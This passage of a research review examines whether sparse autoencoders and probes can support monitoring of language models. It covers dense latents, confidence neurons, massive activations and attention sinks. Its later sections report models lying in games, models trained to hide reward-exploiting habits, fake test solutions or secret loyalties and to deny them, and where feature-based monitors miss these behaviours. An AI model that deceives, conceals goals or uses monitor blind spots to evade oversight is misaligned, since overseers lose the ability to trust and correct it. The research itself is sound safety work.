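The FVU measures how much of an activation the SAE fails to rebuild, but not how much of the model's computation depends on the missing part. Researchers can roughly estimate that dependence with Anthropic's attribution graphs, which they use to trace how a model reaches an answer. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each active latent becomes a node in the graph, and the links show how strongly the nodes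 influence each other on one prompt.

The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the graph includes an error node for each layer and token. Each error node contains the difference between the prediction and the true output, so the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly. The error nodes influence later nodes, but their contents are unexplained.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports replacement scores from Anthropic's 2025 study of an 18-layer model. The replacement score is the share of influence, counted along whole paths from input to output, that never passes through an error node. It was 0.61 with a transcoder whose 10 million latents could each write to several layers, and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

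Most of the difference between the two scores may come from path length. Paths averaged 2.3 steps in the better graphs and 3.7 in the others, and a shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node. A measure based on individual links instead of whole paths was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78). Treating those numbers as the chance of avoiding an error node at each step gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual scores. So the newer transcoder improved the explanation mainly by shortening it. About a fifth of the influence at each step still came from error nodes.

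The unexplained part limits what people can learn from the graphs. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In earlier work by Marks and co-workers, about 100 SAE latents accounted for most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, but removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A reviewer who traces a monitoring alarm back through a graph will therefore often reach a node that nobody can interpret. Much of the error nodes' influence may come from ordinary features that the transcoder rebuilt badly, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that 39% of a model's computation is suspicious.

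### Whether variance is the right measure

Variance can be a poor guide to importance, because a direction can vary a lot while barely affecting the output, or vary little while affecting it strongly. In the two-neuron example, the SAE explained 94% of the variance but lost the only neuron related to deception.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a real version of this problem. A few tokens in many language models have enormous activations, which help to direct attention and depend little on the text. They can put almost all of the variance along one direction. If the SAE rebuilds that direction nearly perfectly, then:

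FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − p)

Here p is the dominant direction's share of the variance. In the example, p is 16/17, so an FVU of 1/17 becomes 1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan also checked public dictionaries:

| Dictionaries | FVU outside the dominant direction, divided by total FVU (median) |
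|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | 98.8 |

Excluding about 0.8% of activations, the most extreme ones, lowers the Qwen figure to about 1.03, and the developers also excluded extreme activations during training. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so this problem hardly affects their results. But a high variance-explained score means little unless the researchers say how they treated the extreme tokens.

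The same direction distorts measurements of causal importance. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by how much ablating each one hurt the model, and 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 had no match. Each SAE had built the dominant direction from a different set of latents whose other effects cancelled out, and ablating one of them broke the cancellation. Removing the direction before training made the top latents much more consistent, and in five of the eight models tested it also made their labels more accurate. So some latents that are important but hard to describe are products of the dictionary rather than parts of the model.

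Variance can also be a poor guide to which parts of a concept matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and co-workers, who split each concept's vector into a small part aligned with the model's effects on its output words and a large remainder. The small part held 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's small part brought the other concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An SAE could therefore miss the part that most affects the model's answers and still explain nearly all the variance, or miss most of the variance and lose little that affects those answers.

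A more direct test is to insert the SAE's copy into the model and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often report the result as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with ĥ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with ĥ is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 10, the score is 97.5%. It is this high mainly because zeros do so much damage, the same problem that Li and Janson found with zero ablation. The reconstruction looks worse when the damage it causes is compared with the benefit of training. O'Neill and colleagues cite a result from Gao and co-workers, who inserted the output of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

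Insertion experiments therefore support the view that the error matters, even though variance measures it badly, but they don't show that it contains anything unusual. In early experiments, SAE errors hurt GPT-2's predictions more than random changes of the same size. But Engels and colleagues cite later studies in which this difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared with changes pointing from one real activation towards another, so the errors seem to do about as much damage as any realistic change of that size.

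These experiments also average over ordinary text, which hides rare behaviours, just as averaging hid the importance of the bed unit in the network that recognised places. To start testing whether signs of harm lie in the error, one could insert ĥ while a model is deceiving someone. If the deception continued, the dictionary would have captured enough of the activation to support it, though perhaps in latents that nobody has labelled as deceptive. If the deception stopped while the model otherwise worked normally, the error would be a good place to look for what the monitor had missed.

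## Components found to do bookkeeping

Some components that once looked meaningless now have known functions, most of them routine, such as tracking position in the text, setting the confidence of the next prediction, or giving attention heads a harmless target. These findings are the most direct support for the bookkeeping hypothesis. But they explain only some of the components that looked meaningless, and one group of components seems to track the text's topic.

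### Latents that are active much of the time

The usual way of labelling latents works badly for dense ones because so many different tokens activate them. Some researchers suspected that dense latents were artifacts of training and added penalties to get rid of them.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a direct test of this suspicion. The researchers took the dense latents of an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed those latents' directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If the training procedure created dense latents by itself, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had far more dense latents. A dictionary twice the size gave the same result. So the dense activity is in the model, although this test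 doesn't show that the model uses it.

Most dense latents also come in opposed pairs. A latent can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to rebuild a quantity x that can be positive or negative:

x · d = max(x, 0) · d + max(−x, 0) · (−d)

The first latent has direction d and the second −d. If x is rarely zero, one of the two is active on almost every token, so both are likely to be dense. The researchers scored each latent by how nearly opposite its best match was, with 1 for exact opposites. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pairs also appeared in GPT-2 and with a different SAE design. These pairs are part of the reason dense latents are hard to label, since someone who reads only the passages that activate one latent sees only one end of a scale.

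The researchers then wrote an automatic test for each of six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph: mostly before layer 10. Text: all layers |
| Context-binding | Apparently, which topic is active in the current text | More than 75% of changed outputs go the expected way when someone steers the latents | Middle layers |
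| Confidence | Directions that barely affect the scores of the next token | More than 20% of the latent's encoder weight lies in ten such directions | Last layers |
| First letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character | Last layer |
| Part of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
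| Main direction of variance | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Usually one pair per layer |

The position latents are the easiest to understand. To predict a full stop, a model needs information about how far into the sentence it is, so this is useful at every token. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs rather than newline characters.

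The last class is defined by where a pair of latents lies, not by what the pair does, so it is hardly an explanation. The test for confidence latents is also based only on location, but there is experimental evidence that they have a function.

### How a model lowers its confidence

After its last layer, a language model normalises the residual vector h, rescaling it to a standard length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

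Suppose h = u + n, where n lies in directions that W almost ignores and u is at right angles to it. With the simplest kind of normalisation, and with d coordinates in h:

scores = W (√d · h / ‖h‖) ≈ √d · W u / √(‖u‖² + ‖n‖²)

A neuron that adds to n has almost no direct effect on the scores, because W maps n to almost zero. But it makes the vector longer, and normalisation divides by that length, so u and every score shrink by the same factor. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Doubling the vector's length halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence in its top token without changing the order of the tokens.

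*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that work this way. The researchers began with a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had large output weights but seemed to barely affect the scores. Training penalises large weights, so it was unlikely to have kept these for no reason. The researchers found that the unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions, and that these neurons write almost entirely into them.

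To test the mechanism, they replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in loss twice. The first time, normalisation could respond to the change, which gave the total effect. The second time, they froze the divisor at its original value, which gave the direct effect. The share that runs through normalisation is then:

1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects were about equal. For six of the suspected confidence neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B have similar neurons. Many standard methods treat the divisor as fixed, so they would have missed the mechanism.

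In text that repeats itself, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which reduces the risk of a large loss from a confident wrong prediction. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from what the model would guess if it knew only how common each token is.

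The dense latents in Gemma give similar results. At the last layer, latents in the confidence class make up 40% of all dense latents. The combined activity of one pair closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, so the pair normally makes the model less certain. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the divisor. Some other latents in the class had a negligible effect on entropy, so their function is still unknown.

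Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. Confidence neurons work through that divisor, and they became inactive, as expected. The loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on text similar to the retraining data, so confidence regulation is useful, but a model mostly works without it. On less familiar text, the largest model became extremely overconfident about a few sequences, which raised its average loss from 2.4 to 130. The loss of confidence regulation might have caused this, but so might the unfamiliar tokens in those sequences.

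"Confidence" may be too narrow a description. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies cases where a text contradicts something the model learned in training. It reports that ablating these neurons is more likely than ablating random neurons to change whether the model relies on the text or on what it learned. Rescaling all the scores equally can't change which token comes first, so if the model always picks the top token, the neurons must also have some effect on the content of answers.

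### Attention sinks and massive activations

At each token, an attention head spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones. The attention weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when none of these tokens is relevant to the head. In many models, most of this weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

The information a head would copy from the first token is usually close to zero. Writing A₀ for the weight on the first token, this gives:

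head's output ≈ (1 − A₀) × (weighted average of what the other tokens contribute)

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the attention sink as a gate. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token runs at about a tenth of its strength. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) mentions a proposal that sinks also keep a model from blending its tokens too thoroughly as they pass through many layers.

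Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, the enormous values that can inflate an SAE's variance explained. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four of them among roughly 40,000 activations at a layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The researchers changed these few numbers at the layer where they first appear:

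| Change to the massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model can't work without these numbers, but it works just as well when they are the same for every text. This is a far more extreme form of the pattern Yavuz found in the neurons for capital cities. But the tests used ordinary text and questions, so they could have missed a rare behaviour that depends on the small remaining variation (about 5%).

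Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how the process starts in the same model. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over everything before them. Averaging evens out differences, so the first token's vector has unusually high variance. In the second layer, a single MLP neuron, number 7890, responds strongly to this and writes mainly into a few coordinates, including number 2533, one of the two that hold massive activations. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it also became a sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the vector entering the MLP. That coordinate has to be very high in some models and very low in others.

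The massive activations stay in the residual stream until one or more late layers cancel them by adding numbers of similar size and opposite sign. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the layers in between use them. Each layer normalises the vector before reading it. Because a few huge coordinates dominate the vector's length, normalisation shrinks all the others almost to zero, and the first token's normalised vector is nearly the same in every text. Attention heads can then learn to recognise this token and attend to it by default.

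An existing model may depend on this arrangement. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that no sinks formed at any depth in LLaMA3 8B after researchers removed the first layer's MLP contribution to the first token. But a model trained differently can do without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them with an extra normalisation step. The step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8, but the sinks remained. Another change, which let heads scale down their own output, nearly eliminated the sinks with little effect on perplexity. That fits the idea that sinks are mainly a way of reducing heads' output.

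### The handful of neurons that can wreck a large model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys the model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, and set them to zero from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, this took three neurons, and perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400. In Llama-3.3-70B, it took seven, and perplexity rose from 5.4 to 3.9 million. Both models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. (The abstract also mentions a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, but that happened in Gemma-7B.)

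Such neurons seem to be an extreme case of components that are causally important but have no describable role. Massive activations are the obvious explanation, and several findings support it.

The neurons cluster in the first and last layers, where massive activations also enter and leave the residual stream. Most are in the down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP writes its result into the stream. The closest match comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on a descendant of Llama 2 7B. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing five neurons, three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last, wrecks the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLPs of these same two layers create and cancel the massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

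Apple's *The Super Weight* describes single weights that have an outsized influence on a whole model. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives the location of the one in Llama 2 7B. It is the connection from neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, which Li and colleagues had identified as a source of the sink.

The same neurons are also critical regardless of the text. Qin and colleagues found the same three in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 16 passages in five languages. In the Llama and Qwen families, disabling the neurons found in one version also wrecked other versions with different training. This is what one would expect of neurons that maintain a constant rather than handle particular content.

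Finally, Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' activity by various factors instead of just deleting it:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,295 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,939 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Halving the neurons' activity does little harm, and reversing its sign does far less harm than deleting it. If the neurons carried detailed information, reversing the sign would give later layers the wrong signal and should do at least as much harm as deletion. If they serve to dominate the vector's length, size should matter more than sign, and halving a number hundreds of times larger than its neighbours should change little. This also explains why Qin and colleagues could not find the neurons with gradients, which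 measure the effect of small changes.

The neurons also back each other up. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three left it below 25, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Removing only one neuron at a time would have made all four look unimportant.

Qin and colleagues do not accept that these are merely neurons with unusually large values, known as massive activations. They report that the model collapses in the same way at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not massive activations, because a model that has lost a large constant it relies on will fail at any precision. They also report that removing the neurons did not change the sizes they tracked at the normalisation steps. This looks like better evidence, since deleting a massive activation should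 make the first token's vector much shorter. But a change of exactly zero in every layer is implausible for a model whose output has collapsed, unless they measured something that normalisation holds fixed. They leave the connection with attention sinks to future work.

Massive activations don't obviously explain why some models are so much harder to disrupt. It took 45 neurons to disrupt Qwen2.5-32B, and its perplexity reached only about 100. InstructBLIP, an image-and-text model, took at least 1,200.

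Massive activations probably account for most of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter models. Qin and colleagues rescaled the critical neurons or set them to zero, but did not run the decisive experiment of setting them to their averages. If a model still works normally with those neurons averaged, as LLaMA2-7B did with averaged massive activations, then the neurons supply constants, and a monitor would learn almost nothing about a conversation by reading them.

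### The dense latents nobody has explained

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, and the classification is based on one small model and one dictionary size. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining dense latents are noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

Others may be mixtures of dense signals. Suppose the model keeps two quantities, p and q, in directions d₁ and d₂, and both are nonzero at almost every token. An SAE can rebuild them separately, or it can use the sum and difference:

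p d₁ + q d₂ = ½(p + q)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(p − q)(d₁ − d₂)

Both versions are exact. For ordinary features, the penalty on activity favours the separate version because it leaves more latents at zero. That advantage largely disappears if p and q are almost never zero. The SAE might then learn two latents that each track an equal mix of position and confidence, and neither latent would pass a clean test for position or for confidence. So an unexplained latent could still be made entirely of bookkeeping signals.

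The unexplained dense latents could also do something other than bookkeeping. Position, part of speech and entropy are easy to compute for any text, so it isn't surprising that the classes with clear meanings are of this kind. The researchers didn't test whether any dense latent was related to deception, the model's opinion of the user or its belief that someone was testing it. The finding that many dense latents do bookkeeping is weak evidence about the others, because the researchers explained the ones that were easiest to test for.

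### Slots for whatever the text is about

The context-binding latents are the least reassuring class. They appear in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. When the topic changes, activity often switches from one latent of a pair to its opposite. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

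Automatic labelling fails on such latents. When a language model labelled one of them from passages in a single text, it gave specific labels, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the effects of trauma on children, but they were different for every text. When the passages came from different texts, it gave vague labels, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, the researchers gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases that activated each latent of a pair. They let the model continue the text normally. Then they deleted the pair's activity, added one of its two directions at twice the strength it had reached in that text, and had the model continue again. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.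 When steering changed the verdict, the change went the intended way roughly 80% of the time for the best pairs, compared with about half the time expected if steering had no real effect.

For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when it compared them with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. The direction therefore had a recognisable meaning within a text, but that meaning usually changed from one text to the next.

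Part of this gap may come from the comparison. A continuation about a casino will resemble other phrases about that casino more than phrases from unrelated texts, whatever the latents do. Repeating the test on ordinary latents with a fixed meaning would be a good control, since phrases from other texts should work almost as well for those. The researchers also can't rule out that each latent stands for one abstract property that people find hard to name, such as the difference between a text's main subject and its background.

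If the context-binding interpretation is right, these latents work somewhat like variables in a computer program. Tracking the current topic is bookkeeping, but the topic can be anything, including a plan to deceive the user. A fixed label can't describe such a latent, because a label based on one conversation would be wrong in the next.

However, a pair of opposed latents adds only one number per token to the rebuilt activation. That number can at most mark which of a text's topics is active and how strongly, so facts about a casino, for example, must be somewhere else in the model's activity. If labelled features represent the content that the slot points to, a feature-based monitor could still detect a deceptive plan without understanding the slot. Otherwise, the switch between topics might be the only visible sign of the plan, and nobody reading the latent's label would recognise it.

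## Whether signs of harmful behaviour lie outside the described features

Researchers can test for signs of harmful behaviour outside the labelled features by training two detectors on the same conversations, one using only SAE latents and the other using the whole activation. If the second does better, the activation contains useful information that the latents lack. Several groups have made this comparison since 2025, mostly to find out whether SAEs were worth using. The detector trained on the whole activation has usually done as well or better.

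### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, regardless of whether the model complied. Their harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and used another 3,850, with different sources, jailbreaks and harmless alterations, to test whether a detector worked on unfamiliar material.

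A linear probe on the whole activation had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Small groups of about 5 to 20 latents fitted it almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected these groups to do better there than the linear probe, because a few clean concepts seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a sum over thousands of numbers. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

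Small groups might fail just because the useful information is spread over many latents. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activation, ĥ. Since ĥ = D z + c, such a probe amounts to a weighted sum of all the latents, labelled or not:

w · ĥ = (w · d₁) z₁ + (w · d₂) z₂ + … + w · c

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i. This probe's input omits only the reconstruction error e. The table shows how much this omission lowers performance compared with a probe on the whole activation.

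| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Gemma Scope) | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Leaving out the error hardly affected detection on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, a probe without the error would put about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, while a probe on the whole activation would do so for fewer than one in 1,000. So something in the error helped the probe detect new jailbreaks.

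The SAE also helped improve the whole-activation probe it was compared with. One of the best latents for separating the two training sets tracked question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the probe would presumably have relied on them too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Even so, the team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar ones from other groups.

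### Other comparisons

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to identifying an athlete's sport. The test measured whether adding an SAE probe would help someone who already has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average test performance. It also didn't help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

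On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One task was to spot the phrase "living room" when some of the test text had been changed to another language. The eight latents chosen for the probe included one for living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024. So some of an SAE probe's poor performance on unfamiliar text comes from irrelevant latents, not from anything missing in the dictionary.

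Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results for SAEs. They trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o, took each latent's highest value in each passage, and trained a probe on the 1,000 most useful latents. With enough examples, this probe beat one trained on the last token's activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. For harassment, a probe on only ten latents was competitive.

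But the SAE probe also used more of the text, since it covered every token. Taking the highest values of the raw activations made the ordinary probe worse, so the SAE does seem to make this kind of pooling possible. Attention probes also use the whole passage, and learn how much weight to give each token. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooled latents don't consistently beat attention probes. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes also generalised worse than the last-token probe in two of four tests with a new language or format.

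Results from 2026 mostly confirm the earlier ones. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) reports that detectors of conversation topics did about as well on raw activations as on latents, although the latents allowed smaller detectors. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that an SAE probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate than an ordinary probe but easier to interpret. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design that beat older SAEs clearly on one benchmark but only marginally on the 113 tasks. This fits the suspicion in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE much more useful.

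One result, however, favours latents over raw activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, switching one such detector from raw activations to latents raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. Latents may therefore be most useful when nobody has examples of the harm. This doesn't show that labels on the latents are useful, though, because the method doesn't use them.

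Goodfire, a company that develops SAEs, objects that most tests use clean, well-labelled data with little change between training and use, and may therefore underestimate SAEs. This fairly describes many of the tasks, but Google DeepMind also tested unfamiliar data, as did Kantamneni and colleagues, and the SAE probes did worse there.

### What a gap between the detectors shows

When a probe beats the latents, the SAE has lost or scrambled some information, but that doesn't mean the model is doing anything harmful in the part the SAE missed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows such a gap in artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes recovered the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.) This gap can't be a sign of hidden harmful behaviour,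 because the activations don't come from a model with plans or behaviour.

A simple threshold could produce the pattern Smith and colleagues found. Suppose a latent for harmful requests stays at zero unless its score exceeds 1. A plain request scores 3, but the same request inside a new jailbreak scores 0.8. The latent is then zero, and the SAE leaves the 0.8 in e, where a probe on the whole activation can still use it. A probe on the latents alone would lose little on familiar prompts and more on unfamiliar ones, even though the missing signal belonged to a concept with a good label.

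Reading the scores before the threshold is applied would test this. Tillman and Mossing did so for film reviews and found that the unthresholded scores at the last token were competitive with the raw activation. But removing the threshold made no real difference for pooled latents.

Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts rather than one the model itself uses. A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes a similar point, that SAEs may capture the model's own concepts instead of the ones people want to detect. That could explain why a few latents fell short, but not the loss from the probe on ĥ, which could give any weight to any latent. Important directions may be missing from the dictionary, or the training prompts may not have revealed which latents would work on new jailbreaks.

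The hidden-danger hypothesis needs stronger evidence than Google DeepMind's experiment. The experiment measured only detection and did not alter e to see whether the model behaved differently. It also concerned the user's intentions, which are a property of the text the model reads, so the model's own deception would be a better test.

### Lies that labelled features and probes miss

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two kinds of input on lies told by language models. Latents and whole activations from Gemma 2 27B did about equally well, so the error seems to have added little here. The kind of lie made a much bigger difference. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, a linear probe trained on other lies often failed:

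| What the model lies about | AUROC, probe trained on other lies | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it has been told the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. The right-hand column comes from activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, so the two columns differ in more than the training examples. The right-hand column may also reflect quirks of each dataset that have nothing to do with lying. Still, the activations clearly contained information that separated lies from honest answers, and the first probe read the wrong direction even though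 it had access to the whole activation.

Feature labels can also be an unreliable guide to deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a party game where the model was secretly the leader of one side and would probably lose if it admitted this. Every model lied at least once. In Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it from lying, although adjusting a feature for bananas did control whether it mentioned bananas.

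Many of these features may represent discussion of deception, much as most of the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 represented discussion of desperation. The model may also treat a bluff in a game differently from fraud.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading. This time they ignored the labels and looked for the latents that differed most between answers where the model made the trade and answers where it refused. The two groups separated clearly, which suggests that the dictionary contained useful information outside the latents labelled as related to deception.

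With about 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents will differ by chance. In the smaller of two models, the top latents had labels about securities regulation, trading and code for executing trades, so they may just have tracked whether the answer contained a trade. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and some models played the game only a few times.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

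Researchers can also train a model to have an unwanted behaviour and test whether an auditor finds it. In an early example, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

For their own benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia or faking solutions to programming tests. They also trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little overall.

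SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With one of them, the investigator found the habit in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them, because labelled features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask the right questions. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

In another model, a feature for the input and output format of programming contests hinted at the model's habit of faking test solutions. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the habit. The described features contained a clue in this case, but the investigator used it poorly.

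Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Labelled features helped a smaller auditing model guess the secrets from ordinary conversations. Making the model continue a sentence such as "My secret is" when the auditor asked directly worked far better, succeeding over 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of secret.

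Cywiński and colleagues suggest that internal readings did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without activating its representation of the secret, which leaves nothing to read on many attempts. A monitor would then have no evidence in either the described features or the undescribed part. It would have to read the model while the model was using the secret.

Neither audit measured what the undescribed part could have added. Sheshadri and colleagues discarded tokens whose most active features had no common theme, treating them as noise. Cywiński and colleagues ranked latents by this score:

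score = average activity on the selected tokens × log(1 / share of all text on which the latent is active)

For the same average activity, a latent active on one token in 10,000 scores about 13 times as high as one active on half of all tokens. This scoring is a sensible way to find specific clues, but it ranks dense latents at the bottom of the list.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

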